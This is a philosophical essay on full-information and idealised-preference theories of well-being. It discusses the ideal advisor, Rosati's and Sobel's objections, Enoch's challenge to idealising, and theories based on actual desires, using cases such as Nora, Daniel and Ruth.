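The argument about vanilla seems too strict. A man can have reason to trust his advisor without inspecting the advisor's sensations. If he had followed the advisor's recommendations about food twenty times and been glad each time, he would have public evidence that the next one would turn out well. People trust friends' opinions about films on the same basis. Shemmer could answer that a good record shows that the advice works, but not what justified the advisor in giving it the first time.

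We could also avoid part of the problem by asking what the advisor would want to happen to the man, rather than what the advisor would want him to want. The advisor can hope that the Bond film is sold out and the man ends up at the drama, which requires no unexplained change in the man's desires. Similarly, Lonnie first drank 7-Up because he liked what was familiar, and it did him good before he had any desire for clear fluids.

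This change leaves open what the advisor should care about when he considers the man's life. Railton's wording suggests a partial answer, because A+ considers what he would want if he were to find himself in A's place. He may then need no benevolence towards A, only the concern that people ordinarily have for their own future. It is less clear whether we can describe that concern without calling it a concern for one's own good.

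## Whether a fully informed self is possible

Many accounts of idealised preferences assume that one improved version of a person could look over every life open to her and rank them all. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the appeal of this bird's-eye view, which would take in everything the person would see and feel in each possible life, but doubts that anyone could occupy it. Velleman had criticised Brandt's version of full information in 1988, and Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the whole approach was unworkable. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, raised related doubts.

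### The argument from experience

These critics argue in different ways, but a common version of the argument runs as follows:

1. If a person's good is what she would want with full information, there must be a single standpoint from which she could rank all the lives she might lead.
2. She cannot rank a life properly unless she knows what it is like from the inside.
3. Knowing some lives from the inside prevents her from knowing others that way, or changes what they seem like.
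4. So there is no standpoint from which she could rank them all.

The theory needs a single standpoint because someone's preferences have to determine the person's good. The demand for knowledge of what experiences are like comes from the cases that first led philosophers to idealise preferences. The man who had never tried pineapple needed to know its taste, which no list of facts about the fruit would have given him. Sidgwick's champagne drinker knew all about the after-effects but did not feel them in advance.

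The distinctive part of the argument is the claim that experiences exclude or alter one another. A first kiss is a simple example, because part of the experience is not yet knowing what kissing is like. An advisor who has already lived through a forty-year marriage, even in imagination, has that knowledge and so can't have the experience she is supposed to assess. More intelligence or a better memory would not help, because the obstacle is what she already knows.

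Many choices would not change the person making them in this way. Norlin (1995), a review of Rosati's article, gives the example of choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. Someone can try both and compare them, because her tastes would be the same after either one. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is deciding whether to develop certain feelings or stifle them, and either life would change the person who does the comparing. The argument therefore threatens a full-information account mainly where a choice would affect someone's character.

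### Learning about a life by report

One reply to the argument is that a person need not know a life from the inside. Nora, the violist who was choosing between an orchestra and a health department, could read the diaries of people in both careers and interview their families. Loeb gives three examples in which a report is enough to improve a preference. He would not want to drink from a glass if he learned that it held poison, or to see a man hanged if he learned that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused. He would be less keen to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers.

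One sentence would be enough in each of these cases, but not for the pineapple. In *Against Utilitarianism*, gwern summarises Sobel's argument, including the relevant premise that experiences may contain information people cannot get in any other way. A reader asked in reply whether this was the fallacy of Mary the colour scientist. Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson, knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she seems to learn something. Some philosophers think she gains only an ability, such as the ability to imagine red, and no new fact.

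A preference theorist doesn't need to settle whether Mary gains a fact or an ability when she first sees red. Either way, seeing red might change which curtains she prefers, and the theory is about what she would prefer. Reports of an experience are inadequate whenever having it would change a preference that the reports would not.

Imagination might do better than reports. A novelist can imagine jealousy without becoming jealous, and most adults have some idea of what it was like to believe in Father Christmas. So people can appreciate innocence, at least to some extent, after losing it. Perhaps an advisor with unlimited imagination could appreciate a first kiss in the same way. But adults tend to find the old belief charming, while the child simply took it to be true, and this difference may affect how much adults would value having it back.

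A more radical reply is that the advisor should judge a life from outside even if she could experience it from within. A commenter made a similar point in response to *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, which asks whether Sobel's objections also affect a plan to base an AI's goals on idealised human preferences. He says that if he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an idealised version of himself to treat the strength of that craving as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather it judged his possible experiences by his current values, including his views about which new desires would be worth having.

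A similar difficulty arises in comparing the well-being of different people. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* argues that a spectator may be unable to take on another person's traits without changing who she is. It therefore proposes that she rely on sympathy, meaning care and concern for the other person, rather than empathy, which requires her to put herself in that person's position. An advisor might likewise care about Nora in each of her possible lives without having to become each of those Noras.

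This works well for heroin, because we are confident that the addict's standpoint is distorted. It is less convincing when someone's present values are narrow. For example, a man who despises music but is wondering whether to learn an instrument would get advice based on the outlook he is thinking of changing. The advisor could look past his contempt if she relied on sympathy, but requiring sympathy would make the definition circular, as requiring benevolence would.

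### Living the lives in turn, with and without amnesia

If the advisor has to know each life from the inside, perhaps she could live them all in turn, but each life would affect how she experienced the next. After life as a banker, she would experience a convent as a series of losses, while after life as a nun she might find a bank noisy and pointless. The two orders could lead to opposite preferences, and none of the possible orders (3,628,800 for ten lives) is neutral.

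Sobel considered amnesia the most plausible remedy. The advisor lives one life, forgets it completely, and then lives the next, so that in each life she experiences a first kiss as her first. When she has lived them all, her memories return together and she compares the lives.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* reports two objections that Sobel made to this. First, suddenly remembering a life from one point of view may be very different from living it from another. By the time the advisor remembers the kiss, she also remembers thousands of others, so the original problem returns. Second, the process might drive her insane. A theorist could require her to stay sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to the actual person to speak for her would stay sane through it.

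To avoid the problem with memory, the advisor could give each life a mark out of ten just before she forgets it and later compare the marks, but the marks may not be comparable. Suppose she gives nine to life as a nun, because she feels close to God, and eight to life as a jazz singer, because she has an audience every night. She gave these marks as two different characters with different standards, so the nun's nine may not be worth more than the singer's eight. Comparing them is much like comparing the satisfaction of two separate people. Rosati notes that Allan Gibbard defended a nineteenth-century view of this kind, on which the problem of comparing people's utilities also arises within a single person.

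Sobel's remaining worry is that experienced advisors may look down on ordinary lives. An advisor who has known far better lives might see the actual person's life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that this person would be better off dead. The verdict would reflect how far her life falls short of the advisor's, whereas the theory should measure how good it is for her.

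A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests a remedy based on prospect theory, which says that people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position. Losses typically feel about 2 to 2.5 times as bad as equal gains feel good. Suppose the advisor is used to a life worth 100 and the actual person's life could rise from 40 to 60. The actual person would gain 20, but the advisor would see a loss of 40, which might feel as bad as a gain of 80 or more would feel good. The commenter would have the advisor evaluate outcomes rather than changes, while remembering how changes feel to the actual person. That seems right, but it corrects the advisor's reactions instead of just reporting them. The theorist has to decide which reactions are distortions, and more information will not always be enough to settle that.

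### An advisor with no character left

Rosati's main argument against the coherence of the advisor is about character more than memory. A person normally has to be sensitive to appreciate fully what is good about a life of sympathy, and rather insensitive to appreciate a life of obtuseness, including the peace of not noticing other people's troubles. As Norlin explains the argument, an advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to be so chameleon-like that she had no independent personality, leaving no one to prefer one life to the other.

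Sobel wrote, in a passage that Murphy quotes, that people are able to value things as they do largely because of the limitations that the theory removes. Murphy compares this to Michael Sandel's complaint that the imaginary choosers in Rawls's theory of justice are too detached from the particular circumstances that make decisions possible. Someone who has no attachments, never gets tired and always has enough time may have lost some of what makes one thing matter more to her than another.

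Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine an ideal advisor leads to difficult problems, not that such an advisor is impossible. Appreciating something also differs from being disposed to prefer it. A jazz musician may understand what people love about opera and still prefer jazz. Similarly, the advisor could understand the comforts of an obtuse life but keep Nora's warmth, and reject that life because of that warmth.

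An advisor of this sort is coherent, but she is less useful than she seemed. If she keeps Nora's character, her ranking will tend to favour the lives that suit Nora as she is. So the theorist again has to choose how much of Nora to hold fixed, and each choice may give a different answer. (Rosati also argues that an advisor's wishes might have no authority over an actual person who didn't share her concerns, which would be a problem even if the advisor were perfectly coherent.)

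### Settling for less information

Perhaps accounts of idealised preferences should not require full information. Norlin suggests that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts on which the idealised person knows everything there is to know about her options. Rosati might accept an account that required the person to know only everything she was capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of ordinary optimal conditions, in which a person is free from emotional distress and aware of the available information.

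This much information is enough for the cases of the poison, the unhappy marriage and the taste of pineapple. It also gives us a recognisable idealised self, since most people have occasionally been calm and well informed. But pieces of information within the limit can still conflict. Nora may be capable of learning what it is like to spend her life in an orchestra, or what it is like to spend it in public service, but not both. "Everything she is capable of knowing" would then describe two different bodies of knowledge.

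Even a limited set of facts doesn't determine how a person should think about them. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy requires that facts be represented vividly, but this can be done in more than one way. A man considering an operation that leaves one patient in ten deaf could picture the deaf patient sitting in silence at his daughter's wedding, or he could picture the other nine dancing. Both pictures are accurate, and neither contains the praise or blame that Brandt excluded. If the first leads him to refuse the operation and the second leads him to accept it, we need to know which picture, or what mixture of the two, counts as being properly informed. Picturing all ten patients for equal lengths of time sounds fair, but the facts alone don't establish that they should be weighed this way.

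A theorist could also accept that the ranking has gaps. On this view, the argument shows that a person's good does not rank all her possible lives, and the theorist should call one life better for her than another only when she could properly compare them. Nora could still be better off with one flat than another, or with a kind manager than a cruel one. A commenter on gwern's summary suggested that it may be possible to make every comparison that actually comes up, even if others are impossible.

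I think this is too optimistic about marriage, parenthood and religious conversion, which are fairly common and may change the person making the comparison. But people who have thought hard about such choices often suspect that neither option was better, so a theory that leaves some of these options unranked may be accurate.

### Too many ideal selves

A person may instead have many fully informed selves who disagree, though each could be coherent, sane and able to rank every life. Sobel raised one version of this problem, which *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* calls the objection from too many voices. A person's outlook changes over time, so her idealised self at twenty may differ from her idealised self at fifty. Choosing one age seems arbitrary, and nobody has shown that the two selves would agree.

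The problem can arise even at a single moment. Daniel is twenty and could become a doctor, a painter or a monk. He could learn everything about these lives in six different orders. Suppose that three of the orders are equally good ways of becoming informed and the others are worse for some reason. By the end, he knows exactly the same facts whichever order he follows, but what he learns early affects how he responds to what he learns later. The three good orders lead to these rankings:

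- Order A: medicine, painting, monastery
- Order B: painting, medicine, monastery
- Order C: medicine, monastery, painting

| Comparison | Order A | Order B | Order C | Unanimous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine or painting | Medicine | Painting | Medicine | No |
| Medicine or monastery | Medicine | Medicine | Medicine | Yes |
| Painting or monastery | Painting | Painting | Monastery | No |

If one life is better for Daniel than another only when all his ideal selves prefer it, the theory settles only one of the three comparisons, that medicine is better for him than the monastery. This still gives him some guidance, because it rules out the monastery as long as he can become a doctor. If no medical school will take him, the theory leaves open whether painting or the monastery would be better.

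Much of what divides Daniel's ideal selves may not be ignorance, so more information might not bring them together. If Daniel cannot work out from what he knows now how much beauty matters compared with relieving pain, he might not be able to even if he knew everything else. Besides discovering facts, he has to balance general principles against particular reactions and decide which of two conflicting desires to give up. There are many ways to do this, and the facts give no reason to prefer one of them.

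Daniel's own views may not settle how he should be idealised. He may trust calm reflection more than passion, or long conversations more than solitary thought. But he may also be as undecided about this as about his career, and his answer might depend on which books he had read or even on the weather. Using an idealised Daniel to choose the method would be circular, because the method determines who the idealised Daniel is.

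Information can even add options. It removes some preferences, as when someone learns that the glass holds petrol, but it also creates preferences for things he had never heard of. For example, a woman who cares above all about protecting the environment might have one ideal self who is a mild-mannered marine biologist, another who is a climate scientist, and a third who has learned that she would find it fulfilling to blow up power stations with close friends. The biologist is horrified by the saboteur, who despises her in turn, although both developed from the same woman and neither has made a factual mistake.

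### Choosing among the ideal selves

Similarity to the actual person doesn't clearly favour one ideal self over the others. Daniel draws every day, visits his sick grandmother on Sundays and has believed in God since childhood. Whether the doctor, the painter or the monk is most like him depends on whether we judge by how many of his present preferences survive, how strong they are or how long he has had them. It would also be odd to favour an ideal self just for keeping more of his present preferences, since the reason for idealising was that they may be mistaken.

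Alternatively, the ideal selves could vote. With two points for a first place and one for a second, medicine gets five points, painting three and the monastery one. Majority voting produces the same order. With other rankings, a majority could prefer medicine to painting, another painting to the monastery, and another the monastery to medicine, which is a familiar problem when groups of people vote.

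Even when there is a clear winner, the result depends on how many ideal selves vote. If one more good order of learning produced a self who ranked painting first, medicine second and the monastery third, medicine and painting would tie at two votes each in a direct contest. If two such orders were added instead, painting would win by three to two. Daniel's good would depend on how finely we divided the ways of learning into separate orders, which has nothing to do with him.

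*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* discusses a parliament in which several extrapolated versions of a person vote and trade with one another, so that a version who cares a great deal about one issue can give way on others. No member has to live more than one life, which avoids the need for amnesia but leaves no member with the experience to compare all the lives. The choice of members also matters, because if most possible lives would drive the person mad, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would probably be mad.

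Another worry is that nobody could care about the result. No actual person could work out how thousands of hypothetical selves would vote. Even if Daniel learned that painting had won, he could reasonably be unmoved, because the selves who chose it might have had incompatible reasons. Subjectivists wanted a person's reasons to be connected to what moves him, and such a vote might weaken that connection.

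An alternative modelled on trusteeship gives the choice to the actual person. Daniel should do what one of his ideal selves would want him to do, namely the one he would choose to be if he were aware of them all. Like a trustee managing someone else's property, that ideal self may use its own judgement and need not follow Daniel's present wishes. People already think in a similar way when they choose a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they do not want to become the sort of person who succeeds in it.

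Daniel can make the final decision, even though he is ignorant and inconsistent and his preferences needed correcting, because every candidate he chooses among is already fully informed. He therefore cannot choose a life that rests on mistaking petrol for gin. If he commits himself to painting and later starts living as the doctor would advise, he may be making a mistake, because his ideal selves now have to take account of that commitment and what he would lose by abandoning it.

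Trusteeship deals with some of the indeterminacy but probably not all of it. It assumes there is a fact about which ideal self Daniel would choose. But if the order in which he learned about the three lives could change how he ranks them, the order in which he met the three ideal selves could change which one he chooses. He might also choose out of ignorance, for example by picking the painter because he has a romantic idea of studios and doesn't know, as the painter does, what they are really like.

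### How much indeterminacy a theory can tolerate

A theory can survive some indeterminacy. Some men are definitely bald, even though baldness doesn't begin at an exact number of hairs. Another commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* says we should be suspicious of a theory of heaps of sand that gives a precise answer in every case, because heaps are vague. If a person's good is also vague, an accurate theory of it should leave some questions open.

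The post says that a definition of what is good for someone has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, whereas a method of finding out what is good for her only has to be accurate enough to be useful. The commenter seems right that this asks too much of a definition. But the two still differ when they give no answer. Where a method gives none, there may still be one that a better method would find, but if the definition gives no answer about painting and the monastery, Daniel has nothing further to discover and is not making a mistake whichever he chooses.

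The damage to the theory depends on which comparisons it leaves open. It would be in serious trouble if it did not imply that poison was bad for a thirsty man who wanted to live, since such cases are the reason for having the theory. Leaving open whether Daniel should be a doctor or a painter is less of a problem, because many people already believe that such a question may have no right answer. The saboteur's case is harder to classify. A theory of well-being might allow that her life could go well for her, but a theory of what she ought to do would be much less plausible if it treated her life as equal to the biologist's.

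Even the clear cases are secure only if the theorist can limit which ideal selves count. Daniel's selves agreed that medicine was better than the monastery, but we had set aside three of the six orders of learning without saying what was wrong with them. If we admitted one of these, and it led Daniel to rank the monastery first, medicine second and painting third, none of the three comparisons would be unanimous. Requiring the agreement of only most ideal selves would make the verdicts less fragile, but it would bring back the problem of how to count those selves.

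It is easy to defend excluding an order of learning that would leave Daniel too exhausted to think, or hide half the facts about medicine, because he would not end up fully informed. A powerful book that contains no falsehoods but turns nearly everyone who reads it into an egoist is a harder case. Someone who already values kindness will see its effect as brainwashing, while someone it has converted will see it as insight. The theorist cannot exclude the book for producing the wrong preferences, because the preferences that survive idealisation are supposed to determine which ones are right.

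## Whether idealised preferences should outrank actual ones

Even if everyone had one coherent ideal self, we could still ask why that self's preferences should count instead of the person's own. As we saw, the question is easy to answer if preferences are only evidence of what is good for someone. But *Why idealize?* (Enoch 2005) argues that most philosophers who think attitudes make things good have no satisfactory answer.

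### Correcting a watch

Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge her watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. Now imagine a world where it does, so that whenever the watch shows ten past four, that makes it ten past four. A watch in that world could never be slow, and nobody would have this reason to repair it. Enoch thinks that idealising a person's desires resembles repairing a watch in the imaginary world. His argument runs roughly as follows:

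1. We have reason to improve a way of finding something out when the answer does not depend on it.
2. Subjectivists hold that what is good for a person does depend on her attitudes.
3. So subjectivists cannot defend correcting those attitudes by saying that the corrected ones are more likely to be right.
4. Subjectivists have no other good defence of correcting them.
5. So subjectivists have no good reason to replace a person's actual attitudes with idealised ones.

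Most of the dispute is about step 4. Sobel describes the resulting dilemma for subjectivists. If they base value on actual desires, as is natural for a subjectivist, they get the wrong verdict in many cases. Idealised desires give better verdicts, but using them seems to make sense only if there is already a truth for those desires to match. Arthur Ripstein, Elijah Millgram and Parfit have made similar complaints. They suspect that theorists who idealise already believe that an unhappy marriage is bad for someone, whatever she wants, and adjust the ideal conditions until the theory gives that verdict.

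### Four defences of idealising

To support step 4, Enoch goes through the defences he can find. One is that informed desires are a more reliable guide to value, just as a watch with a new battery is a more reliable guide to the time. He calls this the natural answer, but only someone who believes in an independent truth about value can give it.

Another defence is that the theory gives the right verdicts. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but replies that many different theories could fit the same verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. (Even a list of every correct verdict would fit them, without explaining any.) Sobel doubts that philosophers idealised in order to get the right verdicts, since anyone trying to rig a theory would hardly choose an ideal self whose wishes are so hard to work out. This is only partly convincing, because some of those wishes are easy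 to guess. Although nobody knows what a fully informed Nora would say about the orchestra, she would presumably not want to drink petrol, and a theorist could easily rig a theory to fit cases like that.

Lewis appealed to the ordinary practice of imagining an option more fully when in doubt about it. Sobel adds that people trust their desires most in matters of taste, where they have usually tried the options. Enoch answers that people who imagine an option more fully think they are discovering a value that is already there. They may be wrong, but this belief best explains why they do it. So the practice doesn't support the view that informed desires make things good.

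A theorist could accept this and propose a reform that keeps the habit of trusting informed desires but drops the belief in independent value that went with it. Enoch concedes that his arguments do not defeat an openly revisionary theory like this, and he concludes that only revisionary theories are likely to be able to justify idealising. Sobel points out that Lewis, Brandt, Bernard Williams and Railton all offered their theories as revisionary, so the concession covers several of Enoch's main targets.

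But the concession may be too generous. Someone who stops believing in astrology has no reason to keep drawing up careful star charts. Likewise, if people imagine their options fully in order to detect an independent value, and no such value exists, a reformer has to explain why they should keep imagining them fully.

*Normative Reasons*, a reply to Enoch, argues that when people talk about reasons, they assume only that they can get things wrong, not that there is an independent order of values. It also uses an analogy with colour. Even if an object's colour depends on how it looks to people, it need not depend on how it looks in all conditions. A white shirt is still white when it looks red under a red stage light, because the looks that matter are those in something like daylight. The analogy shows that value could depend on attitudes without depending on whatever attitudes people happen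 to have. It doesn't yet show why the attitudes that matter should be informed ones. People could have settled on candlelight as the standard for colour without much harm, but a person's good does not seem to be a matter of convention.

### Wanting a thing as it is

Sobel offers a defence that he thinks Enoch overlooked. A person learns what an option would really be like through information and experience. Without them, she in a sense desires the option as she falsely imagines it. The woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart might be picturing a husband who shares her sense of humour and wants to hear about her day. No marriage open to her would be like that. She has never properly considered the marriage she could have, so her longing is little evidence of whether she wants it.

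Sobel illustrates this with a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavour. They could do this without knowing which flavour was in which tub, so they would not be steering her towards an answer they already favoured. They also do not need to think that one flavour is her favourite independently of how she responds to it. Each precaution gives her a more accurate impression of what eating the flavours would be like.

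On this account, idealising tracks independent facts about what the options are like, not about which of them is good. This gives the theorist a reason to correct someone's impressions without assuming any prior truth about what is good for her. It can also guide the choice between ways of idealising. Suppose a very sweet flavour is delicious by the spoonful but sickly by the end of a bowl. If the taster is going to eat a bowl, she should try each flavour by the bowl, and we can say so without knowing which flavour she will prefer.

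Sobel also connects the defence to the basic subjectivist idea that wanting something makes it good for a person. If that idea is right, we need to distinguish what she wants from what she only thinks she wants. Sobel admits that people can want things they are misinformed about. But we also say that someone did not "really" want a thing if she wanted it only because she was ignorant of its nature. Sobel takes this to mean that her desire was not responding to the thing itself. He argues that informed desires are more genuinely for their objects, and that this makes them a natural group, whatever verdicts they lead to.

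Sobel mentions another defence, in the spirit of Hume, on which the role of reason is to discover what is true, so desires formed with complete and accurate information are the ones that reason has influenced as far as it can. But he does not think this is what subjectivists had in mind. Williams required only that the idealised person have no false beliefs, and Lewis required only full imagination. If Williams and Lewis had wanted the idealised person to be as rational as possible, they would presumably have required her to know every truth. She needs to know much less than that to have an accurate idea of what an option would be like.

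Sobel's defence therefore does not support every condition that philosophers have placed on the idealised person. It does not support requiring her preferences to be coherent, because the diner whose preferences among desserts form a cycle may know exactly what each dessert is like. The defence supports requiring calm only where strong feeling distorts someone's picture of the options, as it may for a patient who panics before an operation. Sobel also accepts that his defence is weaker if, as he once argued, nobody could accurately imagine all the lives open to her.

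### What remains in dispute

In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch replied to Sobel that philosophers who explain value by people's responses rarely count all of those responses. They privilege some, and they owe a reason for doing so. Sobel's reason is that informed desires are more genuinely for their objects, but we can question both whether that is true and whether it gives those desires authority.

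Suppose a man is looking forward to his dinner but would lose his appetite if he vividly understood how he would digest it. His desire would not survive full information, but it seems odd to say that he does not really want his dinner. Sobel could answer that this information is irrelevant because digestion is not part of what eating the dinner would be like for the man. That seems right, but it means that only how the dinner will seem to him matters. Many people also care about things that will make no difference to how their lives seem to them. A woman may want her husband to be faithful even if she would never find out about an affair.

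The defence also works better for removing desires than for adding them. The woman wants to marry her sweetheart, and we can say that her desire is aimed at something unreal. The man who has never tried pineapple has no desire for it, so there is none to correct. If he is indifferent to it because he imagines it tastes like turnip, we might say that his indifference is also aimed at something unreal. But if he has never heard of pineapple, he has no attitude to it at all. Sobel's theory then relies on a desire he does not have, but which would be perfectly aimed if he did.

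Much depends on whether the burden of proof falls on those who idealise. Enoch grants that if subjectivists began with no bias towards actual attitudes, they could justify idealising simply because it gives better verdicts. But he thinks they do begin with one. Williams wanted a person's reasons to be able to explain what she does, and Railton wanted her good to suit her or engage her. Enoch takes both ideas to be about the person as she actually is. He says nobody would have idealised if theories based on actual attitudes gave the right verdicts.

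Sobel replies that neither Williams nor Railton meant this. Williams wanted to allow that people can fail to be moved by a reason, which would be impossible if reasons had to motivate people as they are. Railton wanted to avoid an account on which a person's good is "intolerably alienating", and a good that someone would welcome if he knew what it was like is hardly alien to him. When parents say "try it, you might like it", they are appealing to the child's own tastes. Sobel adds that Enoch's starting point would give authority to all of a person's desires, including ones she is ashamed of and wishes she did not have, which would be a strange way to keep her good from being alien to her.

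Sobel seems right that subjectivists need no extraordinary reason to count informed desires, since they need not start by counting every actual one. But this shows only that subjectivists may idealise. They might do just as well by choosing more carefully among the desires people actually have.

### The ideal self as a stranger

Rosati objected that an actual person might not share her advisor's concerns, and might then have no reason to care what the advisor wanted for her. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (1999), Noggle draws on Rosati's work to explain how a series of reasonable steps could lead theorists to such an advisor.

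Cathy would love a cat but wrongly believes that she is allergic to them. To idealise her preferences, we remove that belief. Dave is lonely, and it has never occurred to him that a cat would be good company, so we give him the missing information. Someone else believes his friends when they say that opera would enrich his life, but he doesn't want to go because he has never heard any, so we give him the experience. Another man is too shy to enjoy being a stand-up comedian, though he would find it immensely rewarding if he overcame his shyness. If his lack of interest is also a mistake, we have to change his character to correct it.

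Once idealisation can change someone's personality, it is hard to know which changes to allow. If Noggle became more spiritual, he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly, he might leave philosophy for an MBA. Choosing the traits that would most enrich his life would be circular, because the theory was meant to tell us what enriches a life. To be neutral, the ideal observer would have to consider every option with every personality the person could develop. Noggle quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston, who said he could reasonably be indifferent to how such an observer's values differed from his own.

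Noggle argues that a person's good would still depend on what people very unlike her would want, even if the ideal observer is only a vivid way of describing a set of corrected desires, as a defender might say. He suspects that a parallel with knowledge has misled theorists. Ideal conditions for belief can remove everything peculiar to one person's point of view, because what is true for one person is true for everyone. But what makes one person well off may not do the same for another, so a theory of well-being should not remove what is peculiar to each person.

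Sobel replies to the charge of alienation that people do not usually feel alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange for them to refuse because the desires they would form on hearing the answer seemed threateningly alien. This is convincing for restaurants, where visitors ask people whose tastes are likely to resemble their own and expect to keep those tastes. The comedian's case is different, because the version of the man who would love performing lacks his shyness.

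Sobel's defence does suggest where to stop correcting desires, however. Cathy, Dave and the man who has never heard opera all lack an accurate idea of what something would be like for them. The shy man may know exactly how it would feel to stand on a stage in front of strangers, and he may be right that he would hate it. If so, he has no desire to perform even though he pictures it accurately, and Sobel's reason for correcting desires does not apply. The boundary is not always sharp, since a few months of opera can change someone's tastes as well as show them what opera is like. But the theory need not require an observer with every possible personality.

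### Who sets the ideal conditions

Rosati proposed that idealised desires should count only if they would arise under conditions that the actual person finds authoritative, at least when she is sober and aware. This would prevent a theorist from imposing the ideal self on her. But it gives great weight to her views about how she should be corrected.

Suppose Ruth has not spoken to her brother since he stole from their mother ten years ago. When she is calm, she thinks she is better off without him. When she looks through old photographs, she wants to ring him. She knows the same facts in both moods, and neither gives her a false picture of what a reconciliation would be like. So information does not determine which mood her ideal self should be in.

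Ruth might say that she trusts herself most when she is calm. If we take her word as final, we treat her opinion about how to correct herself as the only one of her preferences that cannot be mistaken, and it is not clear why it should be exempt. If she learned that calm reflection would lead her to give up her brother for good, she might take that as a reason to trust calm reflection less.

Asking which conditions an idealised Ruth would trust would be circular, as it was with Daniel. Requiring that she approve of the process after going through it would not help, because people who complete a sect's training often believe that it showed them the truth. A theorist could have a second group of ideal selves check the first group's work, but then someone could ask who should check the second group, and so on, with no natural place to stop.

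The circularity does not affect Sobel's defence of the information requirement, because he can explain, without consulting Ruth's opinions about method, why she should know what each option is like. It does affect theories that also try to derive a single answer from desires that would still conflict if she were well informed.

Another objection is that idealising makes people too passive about their own values. Suppose Ruth should do whatever she would do with full information, and one day she has it. She wonders whether to ring her brother. Because she is already fully informed, she has to decide for herself and can't find the answer by asking what a better-informed version of herself would do.

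A theory based on desires partly avoids this problem, because Ruth does not have to decide what she wants in the way she has to decide what to do. She can just notice that she wants to ring him. But if she also wants not to, she may have to settle the conflict herself, and her decision then helps to create her ideal preference. If she can decide for herself with full information, it is hard to see why, without it, she must defer to what a better-informed Ruth would decide. For example, a man might learn that he would become cruel, and enjoy it, under conditions he had thought ideal. This is a fact about what he could turn into, and he could reasonably reject those conditions because of it.

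The objection has more force against theories of what people should value or do than against theories of well-being. A man cannot make pineapple taste pleasant to him by deciding that it does, and Ruth cannot make a life without her brother suit her by deciding that it will. She has to find out whether it would. The answer may not settle whether to ring him, since she may care about more than her own good.

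### Keeping to the desires people have

If all these problems come from idealising, it may be better not to idealise. Many philosophers have thought this hopeless. Heathwood reports that Robert Adams considered defective desires the gravest disadvantage of theories based on actual desires, and that Griffin called the objection overwhelming. In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) rejects what he describes as an apparent consensus among defenders of desire theories in favour of informed desires.

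The usual way to defend actual desires is to count only intrinsic ones. As we saw, this deals with mistakes about means, such as Ahmed's false belief about when to leave for his train. Murphy also argues that we should not discount a desire merely because a false belief caused it. This is plausible in some cases. A woman might have begun collecting stamps at ten because someone told her they would make her rich. She now knows that they won't but loves them anyway, and her desire for a rare stamp seems no less important because a false belief led to it.

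The philosopher Donald Hubin explains disappointment differently. According to Sobel, Hubin takes someone's disappointment at getting what she thought she wanted as a sign that she never had an intrinsic desire for it. This will often be true, but people can also want something for its own sake and tire of it once they have it. If we treated every disappointment as proof that the desire was never there, no case could count against the theory.

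Enoch objects that theorists who count only some actual desires face the same challenge as those who idealise, since they too have to say why those desires are special. Theorists who count only intrinsic desires have a fairly simple answer. If someone wants a ticket only so that she can hear a concert, her desire for the ticket depends on her desire to hear the concert, so counting both would count the same interest twice.

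The restriction has its own difficulties, though. Heathwood describes a father who wants to see A's on his son's report card. Getting his wish seems good for him, though he may want the grades only as a means to something else. Heathwood also proposes a further restriction in *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2017), where he distinguishes merely being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that the difference matters to well-being. For example, a man may be disposed to visit his dentist without finding the visit at all appealing.

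In the sweetheart case, the woman may want the marriage only because she thinks it will make her happy. If so, getting married is like catching the wrong train, because it won't get her what she wants. But suppose that she wants it for its own sake, with a strength of 10, and that it would frustrate other intrinsic desires, for company and a peaceful home, with a total strength of 40. If a satisfied desire counts as a gain and a frustrated one as an equal loss, the marriage gives her 10 − 40 = −30. If staying single would satisfy those other desires, it gives her 40 − 10 = 30. So a theory based on her actual desires can explain why she should not marry him without appealing to what she would want if she knew more.

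Another advantage of this approach, which Heathwood points out in discussing the man with the cherry allergy, is that it does not depend on a guess about how information would change someone's desires. Some people know that a relationship will make them miserable and want it anyway. A theory based on informed desires may have to recommend the relationship to them, unless it also considers what else they would want. But counting actual desires still makes the marriage good in itself for the woman, as we saw.

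The pineapple case is harder, because the man has no desire for it. We could say that he has a general desire for pleasant tastes and that pineapple is a way to satisfy it. Noggle considers an appeal to general desires of this kind. Most people have such a desire, but a severely depressed person may not care about pleasant tastes, or much else, and might still benefit from a walk or a meal he would enjoy.

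Eden Lin of Ohio State University argues in *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019) that subjectivists do not need to idealise. In this case, they could instead judge each outcome by the desires the man has in that outcome. If he eats the pineapple and enjoys it, he wants the taste to continue, and this desire is satisfied while he eats. The desire is hypothetical beforehand but not idealised, like the preferences that Parfit's reader would have had at the party. On the same approach, caviar is no good to Griffin now because he would not want it even while eating it.

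| Preferences that count | Sweetheart | Pineapple | Caviar for an untrained palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present intrinsic ones | Bad for her if it frustrates enough of her other desires | Good as a means, if he wants pleasant tastes | Not good |
| Intrinsic ones she or he has in the outcome | Bad for her | Good | Not good |
| What the informed self wants for itself | Not good | Good | Good |
| What the informed self wants for the actual person | Not good | Good | Not good |

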